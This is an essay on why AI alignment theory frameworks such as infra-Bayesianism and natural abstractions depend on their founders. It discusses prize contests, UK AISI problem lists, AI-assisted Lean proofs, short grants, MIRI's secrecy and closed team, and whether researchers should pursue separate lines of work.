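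The two contests differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. ARC offered more money in total, spread it over many prizes, gave quick feedback and chose a problem closer to mainstream machine learning. Above all, it divided an unsolved problem into small steps that a newcomer could attempt. An ELK proposal was also much less demanding than an ALTER entry, so comparing 197 proposals with one entry exaggerates the difference in useful work. ARC gave nobody the top prize of $50,000. It soon described the presumption of independence, the subject of its heuristic arguments, as central to its approach to ELK.

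An accessible contest can also lose entrants over time. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds, according to LessWrong. The prize lacked prestige and took a lot of the organisers' time. ARC's contest was brief, so its high turnout doesn't show that people would have kept entering year after year.

### Agreed problems or new viewpoints

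Some researchers doubt that agent foundations is ready for a list of problems. In *What’s next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott all wanted to strengthen the field through a broad range of specific bets by people with different kinds of expertise. MacDermott proposed a "Reverse MATS", in which a junior alignment researcher would assist an established academic in a field such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The academic would supply the methods, and the assistant would point out objections that are well known in alignment but easy for a newcomer to miss.

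Gietelink Oldenziel thought that ideas, rather than money, would persuade academics, who have to see that a problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years mastering. This adds a condition for a usable problem, since a clear question may still suit nobody's skills.

One reader was disappointed that the three had discussed mentoring and grants but no technical problems. The reader thought a paradigm forms when people with many viewpoints agree on which problems matter and one approach then solves many of them. They wanted the field to name its most important problems as specifically as possible, and suggested finding a sound definition of goals with limited scope. People have such goals all the time, but nobody knows how to describe them mathematically. One of the three agreed and said they were open to such a discussion.

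Another reader argued for more open-ended work, because nobody yet knows which concepts of agency make sense and a fixed list could push everyone towards the same mistakes. The reader cited Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, whose curiosity had helped lead to their later theories, and warned that focusing too early on "narrow, concrete problems" could produce irrelevant research.

Shannon had to choose his definitions before anyone could state the central problems of information theory. Once he had proved a limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry, engineers spent decades looking for codes that came close to it, and they could tell without his help when they had succeeded. Open-ended exploration may be the right way to start a framework, but the framework can't outgrow its founder until it has problems that other people can work on and check on their own.

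### Problems in the language of other fields

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to reach people who already have the right skills. Its alignment team takes a proposed method for making AI safe and sketches the complete argument a developer would need to defend. It then looks for gaps in the argument and tries to turn each one into a well-defined problem in an existing field. An expert can work on one gap without understanding the rest of the argument. The team believes ten times as many theorists could work on the problems it already has, most of which don't depend on progress elsewhere.

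Many of the problems come from debate, a proposed way to train AI systems by having them argue in front of a judge. In one version, a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks researchers to prove that exponential time is necessary or find a counterexample. A complexity theorist can work on this question even if they doubt that debate will make AI safe.

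UK AISI's *Learning Theory* states one of Kosoy's problems without infra-Bayesian notation. The problem is to find a "hypothesis language" that gives more weight to simple descriptions of the world and lets an agent find its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. AIXI does not qualify because it considers every computable environment, including ones that would take far too long to simulate. The entry cites Kosoy's own candidate languages, so interested specialists can find her work. Another question on the same page, about agents that can run programs internally and learn from the results, closely resembles her work on metacognitive agents.

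Translating the problem out of its original framework makes it easier to approach but may hide that framework. A learning theorist could answer the question about hypothesis languages and publish the result without reading anything about infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy would have a result she wanted, but her agenda would not gain anyone who could continue it.

UK AISI's lists also have gaps. In its 2025 agenda, the institute acknowledged that many problems were "not concrete enough to work on yet". It also says that many of its questions focus on debate and that it wants to describe other areas in as much detail. Some questions leave the definitions to outsiders. In one, the institute asks for a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a system could at least give its best guess when nobody can establish the right answer. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it invites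 economists to propose "new or different abstractions". Answers to these questions are harder to check, but the questions let outsiders do work that usually falls to a founder.

UK AISI also offers more help than ALTER did. Besides funding, it can provide an experienced alignment researcher for grant recipients to discuss their ideas with. Geoffrey Irving advertised the project on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), he said he wanted more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory, including people who had never worked on AI safety.

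### AI systems as outside contributors

AI systems can now do some of the mathematical work that founders have struggled to recruit people for. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

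Agent theory already has its own examples in the work on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof of their conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents. They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves and announced a proof in August 2025. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that an important step was invalid. In 2026 Lorell went back to the problem using language models and Lean, and after about a month he had a proof that Lean accepted.

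A latent's total error is the sum of three errors. The first is how much information the two observations still share once the latent is known. The other two are how much information about the latent is lost when only one or the other observation is known, rather than both. Lorell proved that the best deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same for every pair of observations. His proof gave C = 1,771, which is far too large to be much use in practice.

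Other people immediately began lowering the constant with the help of AI systems, first to 698, then 517, then 96. Alexis Olson combined several people's work into a single proof, checked in Lean, with a constant below 7. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but other contributors showed that it must be above 2. Someone else proved a version of the result for any number of observations. This work came after Arb Research compiled its 2025 list, and it is the clearest case so far of outsiders proving new results with Wentworth and Lorell's definitions.

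They could join in so quickly because anyone could check a proof by running Lean, and every reduction in the constant was visible progress. Before Lorell's proof appeared, another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean without using AI, and later connected the proof to that version. This removed a common worry about AI proofs, that the computer has verified something slightly different from what people meant.

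Wentworth and Lorell's other bounty was about variables they call "redunds". A variable is a redund if you can learn as much about it from either of two observations as from both together. They wanted to know whether there is always a best redund, one that is nearly determined by the observations and contains nearly all the information in every other redund. Without approximations, the proof is short. If you draw a dot for every possible value of each observation and connect two dots when those values can occur together, any redund must have the same distribution throughout a connected group of dots. A variable that names the group therefore contains all the information that the other redunds do. With approximations, a single very unlikely pair of values can connect two groups that were almost separate, so this argument fails. Grisha Pochuev, an independent researcher who also used language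 models and Lean, found a counterexample. Wentworth thought it was worth $300 of the $500 bounty.

These successes still took a lot of human effort. One person spent about two weeks prompting a leading model to prove the first conjecture, and gave up after it repeatedly found and fixed flaws in its own argument. Lorell's proof was so ugly that he refused to write it out in prose. When Wentworth announced the result, he hadn't read the proof and hoped someone would simplify it. A theory could therefore gain many correct theorems that even its founder doesn't understand.

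AI systems can also help decide which statements to try to prove. One contributor to the first problem preferred a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must explain at least as much of the shared information as the stochastic one does. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that uses a fair coin and a noisy copy of it. The stochastic latent reveals the coin with a small probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing, so it explains only a little of what the two share, and its other errors are correspondingly small. A deterministic latent can't reveal something only some of the time. If it reveals nothing, it explains too little to qualify, and if it reveals anything, its other errors are at least 1/λ times as large as the stochastic latent's. Claude also suggested a weighted version of the theorem that avoids this counterexample. The contributor agreed that the stronger version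 was false and was already considering a weaker one.

Suggesting a variant of an existing conjecture is much easier than deciding which concepts a theory should have. Wentworth found that Claude could write the code for his experiments, but that its suggestions for next steps were still "mostly useless". The contributor who wanted the stronger version admitted using a lot of compute on a problem that didn't seem especially important to natural abstractions. A clear problem with a number to lower attracts people whether or not it matters much to the theory. For now, founders mostly choose the definitions and decide which problems matter, although UK AISI's questions about honesty show that founders can invite others to share this work.

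AI provers could reduce founder dependence or increase it. They let someone like Pochuev settle a founder's question without years of training. But they also let a founder get theorems proved without recruiting anyone, so a framework could gain far more results while its founder remains the only person who knows what to ask next.

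## Grants to individuals and the lack of lasting jobs

A framework needs people who could one day take it over from its founder, even though AI systems can prove theorems for the founder. These people need years to learn the framework, and they need to be paid while they do. Outside MIRI, funders have mostly supported theorists of agency individually, often for a year or less. A founder who is willing to train a successor may therefore have no job to offer.

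### What a short grant pays for

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Wentworth's early work on natural abstractions, has supported many independent researchers. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes a round in which 18 grantees shared $982,469, an average of about $55,000 each. Some received a salary for six or eight months. Joe Collman got $35,000 to continue his independent research on alignment, after earlier grants in 2019 and 2020. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, valued Collman's discovery of a new problem with debate as a training method. But he had seen little finished work and intended to give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again.

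Grants like this let people pursue ideas that no university department would hire them to work on. They can also tie an idea to one person:

1. The grant covers the researcher's living costs while they develop the framework.
2. With a year's income at most, the researcher can't promise an assistant several years of work.
3. The researcher works alone, and wins the next grant by producing results rather than by training people.
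4. When the researcher stops, there is no vacant post to fill, and the funder gives the money to someone with a different idea.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a researcher who had worked independently since the beginning of 2022 said the work was roughly equivalent in stage and scope to starting a PhD. A doctoral student at that stage would normally have a supervisor, fellow students and several years of funding. The researcher had hesitated to publish an agenda, partly because readers might take it as a promise to work on the same things for a long time, or as a sign of a larger organisation.

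University groups also recruit at several levels. The head of the Cooperative Intelligence & Systems (CoSI) lab at the National University of Singapore is looking for PhD students, postdocs, research assistants and visiting students, according to the lab's *Recruiting*. They can choose from a list of the head's own topics, such as how an agent can infer people's goals from their behaviour. Doctoral students have to write a thesis that satisfies examiners, and most learn their supervisor's methods to do it. Few can stay in the same department afterwards, so those who remain in research take the methods elsewhere and may teach them to their own students.

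Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a professor takes on one doctoral student every two years for 30 years, or 15 in total. If a fifth of them later lead groups and half of those keep using the professor's framework, the professor leaves 1.5 successors on average. Under the same assumptions, a founder who lives on annual grants and trains two people in a decade leaves 0.2. As with the spread of Feynman diagrams, a framework can keep growing only if this average is above 1.

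By retirement, a professor has had 30 years to find students who will continue their work, but that doesn't guarantee a successor. Many students drop their supervisor's methods, and a department may replace the professor with someone from a different specialism.

The length of a grant matters less than whether the recipient already has a job. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) announced four Canadian alignment grants of $165,000 each, also for one year, with a possible extension. Two of the recipients, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, hold research chairs, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they are fellows. A chair holder can spend a one-year grant on a student or a postdoc, while an independent researcher has to live on it.

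Individual grants can also support something like a small group. The Long-Term Future Fund paid David Reber to work on the ideas of Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. When Reber stopped, the fund gave James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project for eight months. It also gave $85,530 to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a PhD student at Cambridge whose supervisor, David Krueger, it had supported earlier. In both cases a university had already brought the people together.

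### CORAL's budget

Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), falls between a researcher on an individual grant and a university lab. In an undated request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, Kosoy described a team of two, herself and Alex Appel. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. That is about $200,000 per person, though some of it may have gone to travel, administration or collaborators.

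The money came from five places:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

With five funders, CORAL could probably survive the loss of any one. But MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund made their grants to Kosoy personally rather than to CORAL. If she left, Appel presumably couldn't count on that money, so part of the group's budget, like its research, depended on its founder.

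Kosoy wanted to hire a third researcher for about a year, train them and write papers with them. A year is short for all of this. If the search took three months and learning the theory took six, only three months would be left for new work. The researcher would then need another grant just as the training began to produce results.

The request closed with $0 raised. This is weak evidence about what funders think of the theory, because nobody commented to explain why they hadn't given, and other funders had just paid for a year of the same programme. Gelb has also worked at CORAL, so the group has had more than two people at some point, but the date is missing, so it is unclear whether that was before or after the request.

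Money may not have been the only obstacle. Kosoy named three likely causes of failure: not finding a suitable researcher, hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough, and choosing an unsuccessful research direction. She had already tried to find people to hire through the ALTER prize, which drew one entry.

### MIRI's salaried researchers

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (Vermeer, 2024). Even the lowest figure is more than 13 times CORAL's annual spending. MIRI used the money for many things besides agent foundations, but its theorists had salaries and colleagues, and didn't have to rely on a series of small grants.

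Even so, MIRI struggled to recruit. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, recalled that MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and had required new staff to share its taste in research very closely. In 2017 MIRI added new lines of research, in which staff wrote software to test their ideas and looked for a more transparent alternative to the usual way of training AI systems. Soares believed good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to this work. MIRI aimed to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, but by late 2018 it had added only two.

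### The decision to keep research private

In the same update, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried mainly that a theory of how to direct AI safely might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of theory that would be safe to publish, because it tells a programmer how large the rounding error in a calculation could be but doesn't make computers any faster. Probability theory, by contrast, can't classify pictures of cats by itself, yet it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance whether MIRI's theory would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

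Soares also had other reasons, including that researchers said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing, because they no longer had to ask whether each new idea was dangerous. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time away from research. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism by experiment and intuition. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

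That comparison also supports the opposite policy. As Soares noted, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, which he couldn't have done if Faraday had kept it private. A founder who is still confused about a framework may need an outside reader more than one who has finished it.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because fewer outsiders would get a chance to try working with it. It would also get less feedback, and donors would have less information to judge it by. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but not most of the other drawbacks. Outsiders also lost access to results. Soares mentioned, for example, that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, on self-modification, and said that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually". Until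 it appeared, nobody outside MIRI could check the solution or build on it.

Secrecy explains only part of MIRI's record, since Garrabrant, Demski and others continued to publish on agent foundations. The lack of outside work on logical induction, for example, can't be due to a policy that came two years after the paper. The new directions were the most secret and the first to end. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes "limited progress" on them and quotes Soares's conclusion that they had "largely failed". The work may have failed for reasons unrelated to secrecy, but outsiders who disagreed with Soares couldn't continue it because MIRI had not released the technical details.

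In the same announcement, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, another theory of agents, as the most interesting research it had written up publicly that year.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards communications and policy in 2023. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI advanced, they had come to doubt that this kind of research would produce significant results in time.

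MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it independent under fiscal sponsorship, with MIRI providing a legal home and managing the group's separate funding, but decided against both. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found this surprising, because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, and a halt is useful only if someone spends the extra time on the unsolved problems. The reader also asked how Garrabrant and Demski were "going to eat".

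A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision, since Vermeer expected MIRI to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. The jobs ended when two senior people stopped believing in the research. A tenured professor would normally have kept a salary, and could have gone on taking students, after the head of department lost interest in the subject.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant yet. Discussions about the team's future had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and job and grant applications had taken more since. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. One reader pointed out that to earn a salary this way, he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level he then offered.

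Demski nevertheless planned to continue with tiling agents, which he described more broadly as the problem of when one intelligence can trust another. An agent that builds a more capable successor can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs general grounds for trust, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski also wanted to work more openly. He felt burned out by secret research and thought the lack of feedback had slowed it considerably, although some of his colleagues at MIRI had believed the opposite. He started to hold some of his research calls in public.

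The other members planned to continue as independent researchers, and Garrabrant has since extended his work on finite factored sets. Sam Eisenstat was still on MIRI's research staff in 2026. Much of the research therefore survived the loss of the team, but mostly as each person's own programme. Newcomers could no longer join the team and learn from several of its members at once.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

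More money is now available for alignment theory than when MIRI closed its team, though the main funders' totals don't separate theories of agency from other work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million.

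The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The average grant was about £450,000, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* gives a range from £50,000 to £1 million. CORAL's annual budget is well below the upper limit.

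Much of this money goes to people who already have secure jobs. The institute's examples include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. Unlike independent founders, professors like these can recruit students. But those students will learn economics or the theory of optimisation, and they don't have to learn any of the agent frameworks. Even the institute's programme in learning theory, the field closest to Kosoy's, is mainly about what UK AISI calls "training dynamics" and how they affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

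Some of the new money may still reach the frameworks. Arb Research lists the UK institute, ARIA, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of Kosoy's agenda, but doesn't give amounts. It lists no funder for natural abstractions or tiling agents, though they may have funders it doesn't list.

Public money can also be irregular. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, the institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor can wait for a grant on a university salary, but an independent researcher may have to find another job.

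Some funders pay for students directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 new fellows, chosen from 240 applicants, who will study how AI systems can cooperate. Infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions have no comparable programme, and one would need supervisors who knew those theories.

### Would public money help?

Wentworth has said that he would prefer no funding to government funding. Politicians can't tell useful alignment research from useless research, he argued, so a large sum would attract many projects that don't help. The people working on those projects would soon make up most of the field and decide what counts as success, and competent researchers would have trouble finding one another. In cancer research, clinical trials eventually show which treatments don't work, but alignment has no comparable test. He also feared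 that the money would speed up the development of more powerful AI. Leaving that fear aside, he was unsure whether the money would do more good than harm.

Another researcher replied that the simplest assumption is that more secure jobs lead to more people working on a problem. He pointed to France, which has unusually many permanent academic posts for its size, all publicly funded. French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. He thought Wentworth's own research was more like academic mathematics than cancer research.

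The French record is suggestive, but France also has a long mathematical tradition and selective schools, so the posts may not be the main reason for it. A third participant noted that mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, while in alignment a correct proof may have nothing to do with real AI systems. This is a good reason to be careful about who awards the posts, but a weaker reason to avoid creating them, because short private grants don't solve that problem either.

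### Whether the grants are a cause or a result

Funders may support individuals because there are few groups to support. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 round offers some evidence. Alongside its grants to individuals, the fund gave $177,000 to help turn the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research centre at Oxford, into an independent nonprofit. Its head, Allan Dafoe, had taken a job at DeepMind and could no longer lead it within the university, but Ben Garfinkel was available to lead the new organisation with him. Asya Bergal, who assessed the application, guessed that the centre had achieved most of its impact by training people who went on to do good work there and elsewhere. The fund was therefore willing to support a group that had trained successors, but agent foundations had few groups with a record like that.

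But a founder needs money to hire people before they can build such a record. Small grants tend to keep a framework at one or two researchers, even if they aren't why it was that small to begin with.

MIRI's history is the strongest evidence against blaming the grants alone. It paid salaries for years, and some of its employees founded theories of their own. Garrabrant helped develop logical induction, then developed Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. His freedom to follow his best ideas probably made his work more original, but it also meant that he left each framework for others to extend while he started the next. Doctoral students usually have less freedom, and for several years they have a strong reason to extend someone else's theory. A salaried institute without students can therefore produce more frameworks without increasing the number of people working on each.

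A better test would be to offer posts of several years for work on an existing framework, at institutions its founder doesn't run. At CORAL's rate of about $200,000 per person, three posts would cost $600,000 a year, or 5% of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. If good candidates applied and later published without the founder, a lack of jobs would have been an important cause of founder dependence. If nobody suitable applied, the problem would be a shortage of people or interest. Kosoy's failed request doesn't show which is true, because without the money she had no job to advertise.

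## Founders who follow their own direction

Money for assistants helps a framework only if its founder wants to train people and suitable people want to join. But many able theorists would rather work on their own ideas, whether they are founders or people who could have become a framework's second or third researcher.

### Soares's argument about stacking

If alignment researchers did "stack", in Nate Soares's sense, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. His 2023 argument that they don't has four steps:

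1. The range of possible approaches to alignment is extremely wide.
2. Most people can't make progress on such a problem without an intuition that tells them where to look.
3. Few people have an intuition that could lead to a plausible solution, and those few are thinly spread across the range.
4. So a strong newcomer will probably start a new line of research instead of speeding up an old one.

Soares pointed out that Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy all worked on alignment, yet none had sped up the others' work much. He had also tried a few ways to get several people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction. These attempts all failed, though he allowed that someone else might succeed.

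Soares illustrated the problem with a toy model. Suppose every founder's approach would take 30 years of study to work. If one founder starts in 2000 and ten more start in 2010, the first solution still arrives in 2030. He acknowledged that real approaches differ in length, so extra founders help a little. If three lines of research would take 20, 30 and 40 years, a field that pursues all three will finish in 20, and adding a fourth that takes 25 years makes no difference.

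Soares also thought that good assistants and practical support might double a founder's speed. In his toy model, that would cut the time to a solution from 30 years to 15, which no number of new founders could do. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that founders will join forces, but not a reason for them to work without assistants. It also concerns speed, so it doesn't address whether the work would continue without its founder. A colleague who barely speeds up the work could still carry it on if the founder stopped.

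Soares mentioned one exception, Appel, who from a distance seemed to agree with Kosoy closely enough to speed up Kosoy's work. Appel may have already had a similar intuition, or may have acquired one by reading Kosoy's posts. If people can acquire an intuition by reading, the third step is weaker than it looks, and clear writing could turn a potential rival into a colleague. Lorell's work with Wentworth and Demski's with Garrabrant also suggest that pairs do form, even if larger groups rarely last.

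The second step holds mainly for young theories. Most of the physicists who used Feynman diagrams had no personal vision of quantum electrodynamics and didn't need one, because Dyson had given them rules to follow. The people who lowered the constant in Lorell's theorem about latents needed the statement, some ingenuity and a proof checker. Once a theory has techniques and clear problems, people without a guiding intuition can contribute to it.

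Soares considered the pattern healthy. He thought fields often grow because individuals go in their own directions and later generations follow whoever found something good, as they followed Newton and Einstein. One reader who had watched several young academic fields agreed, but said that in those fields young researchers quickly took up the founders' ideas and spent 20 or 30 years adding details before anyone developed serious criticism. Natural abstractions had serious critics within two years of being stated in 2021, but few young researchers stayed to add the details.

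### Credit for starting something new

Professional rewards could produce the same pattern even if everyone's intuitions were alike. A researcher who starts a framework gets to name it, receives grants to pursue it and has a separate entry in Arb Research's review. Proving a later theorem in someone else's framework earns less credit, and the researcher first has to persuade a funder that the framework matters.

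One researcher who replied to Soares put part of the blame on forum culture. People there enjoy reinventing ideas in their own terms, and readers upvote them for it. An academic journal would probably reject the reinvention, so academics have to build on earlier work. The same researcher thought the field could have understood predictive systems several years sooner if it had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work.

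These two explanations lead to different advice. If researchers work on separate theories because their intuitions differ, better rewards for extending an existing theory will attract few people, because most will still find another direction more promising. If rewards are the main cause, a few well-paid and respected posts for extending existing theories could change what newcomers choose. Both causes probably operate, and they reinforce each other, since it is easier to trust one's own intuition when doing so is also better rewarded.

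### What a founder gains by training someone

A founder deciding whether to take on a trainee faces a similar choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes half a year of the founder's time, and that a trainee who stays works on the framework for four years at 0.3 of the founder's rate. That trainee contributes the equivalent of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 years of the founder's work, but many trainees leave for other work as soon as the training ends.

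| Share of trainees who stay | Founder-years spent | Founder-years returned, on average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

Training increases the amount of research done only if more than about 42% of trainees stay. A founder who cares only about that amount should train no one if they expect a quarter to stay, and would gain very little if they expect half to stay.

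Nobody has measured these quantities for any of the frameworks, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. If the founder can train three people together in the same half-year, the return is 0.9 founder-years even when only a quarter stay. Dyson and Thurston both taught groups. But a founder who believes that dangerous AI is close may count only the next three years of a trainee's work. The return is then 0.45 founder-years even if half stay, which is less than the half-year that training takes. Founders worried about AI therefore have a reason to train fewer people than a mathematician with the same skills would.

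Training someone who could continue the work if the founder stopped mostly benefits the framework and its users, but it takes time from the founder's own research. A reasonable founder who leaves that benefit out of the decision can therefore train too few people for work on the framework to continue.

### Whom founders want to recruit

John Wentworth has written more directly than any other founder about whom the field should recruit. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, he wrote that his hope of the field settling on a good paradigm was "basically dead". He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks they choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems matter for human survival.

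He described two ways this happens. In one, Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most people left in the field are like Bob. In the other, Carol notices that tampered sensors could hide a problem completely. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason why the easier work is useful.

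Wentworth blamed recruitment above all. He believed most newcomers had arrived through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The members were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and he thought they knew too little to get started on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried to train people instead, and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study".

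If he is right, half a year of training is far too little for most newcomers, and a founder does better to recruit people who have already learned the background elsewhere. But Wentworth was recruiting for the whole field, not asking people to extend natural abstractions. He wanted physicists to work on the core problems of alignment in a community mostly separate from the existing one. If the campaign succeeded, it could bring dozens of new theorists into the field and still leave Wentworth without a successor.

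Replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* disputed Wentworth's facts as well as his judgement. According to a commenter speaking for MATS, undergraduates made up only about 20% of its scholars over the previous four or so rounds. About half of those accepted were working professionals, and student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants. Wentworth's account therefore doesn't fit MATS well, but it could still be true of an earlier stage, because someone may first hear about alignment in a student club and apply to MATS years later.

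Another commenter thought the hard parts of alignment require unusual independence and a willingness to stay confused for years, and doubted that they call for a physicist's kind of ability. The commenter noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory. Wentworth replied that he valued physicists mainly for the large amount of applied mathematics they know. He said people usually start making progress on a problem when they notice that it resembles something familiar and borrow the tools that worked there.

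That reply helps explain why new theorists go in different directions. A specialist in thermodynamics and a specialist in information theory will notice different resemblances and borrow different tools, so recruiting people with deep knowledge of many subjects is a good way to get many new frameworks. One commenter with a PhD in string theory offered to join if someone would pay, and said they usually respond to a hard problem by looking for an approach "that no-one else is trying".

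A physics PhD student who also commented would have suited an existing founder better. The student had no research ideas about AI yet, but was "very ok with being an underpaid gopher to someone with grand theoretical ambitions" while learning enough to develop ideas of their own. Other users suggested two fellowships, MATS and PIBBSS. One user advised the student not to be too influenced by the existing field and to work out the problems of minds and AI from scratch. This may be good advice for finding a new idea, but it directs a willing assistant towards becoming another founder.

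Kosoy agreed with Wentworth that most contributors need at least PhD-level skills, but she didn't think they had to be physicists. She said her own programme has "significant room for strong mathematicians" who can make progress on fairly concrete problems, even if they add little to the concepts. So for a good part of her work, she rejects the second step of Soares's argument. Her ALTER prize and her attempt to hire a third researcher also suggest she wants colleagues. If infra-Bayesianism still depends on her, a preference for working alone is probably not the main reason.

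Kosoy also thought that Wentworth had overlooked MIRI's influence. MIRI had started agent foundations, so when it gave up, many people concluded that every such approach must fail. Its extreme pessimism also discouraged people who might otherwise have tried. A founder's loss of confidence can therefore reduce the number of people who join other researchers' frameworks too.

Some replies were much less friendly. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise the Iliad conference, answered with a parody about a researcher called John who dismisses other people's work without trying to understand it. A later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a sensible choice of tractable problems.

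The criticism most relevant to founders concerned persistence. One commenter observed that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and that Paul Christiano once listed 27 points on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky. The commenter concluded that most of the theorists' views must be wrong, so a researcher who never changes direction could spend many years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. The commenter guessed that such persistence had done as much harm as the search for easy problems. The warning is fair, because eight years of commitment to a framework would look the same from outside if the framework were a mistake.

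### The case for separate lines

Disagreement about the right approach can also be a reason to try several. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that when every theory has deep flaws and experiments are dangerous, the field should ["let schools proliferate"]. It complains that researchers had concentrated too much on a few approaches, but grants that the field may not have the time or resources for many more.

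The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave this argument a mathematical form in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising. If each chemist therefore studies the photographs, the whole group fails when only building models would have worked.

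In the simplest version of his model, n people who use a method have a probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success. Here p is the method's chance with unlimited workers, and k describes how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the two methods can succeed. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are ten chemists, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.3. The formula gives 5.85, so about six should use the better method and four the worse one. Their combined chance of success is then 63%, compared with 48% if all ten use the better method.

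Kitcher then asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. He assumed that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so a less crowded method can offer better odds of the prize even if it is less likely to work. The chemists would switch methods until seven used one and three used the other. Their chance of success would then be 62%, almost as good as the best possible. Ambition can therefore benefit everyone by spreading researchers across methods, which is the best defence of theorists who insist on their own direction.

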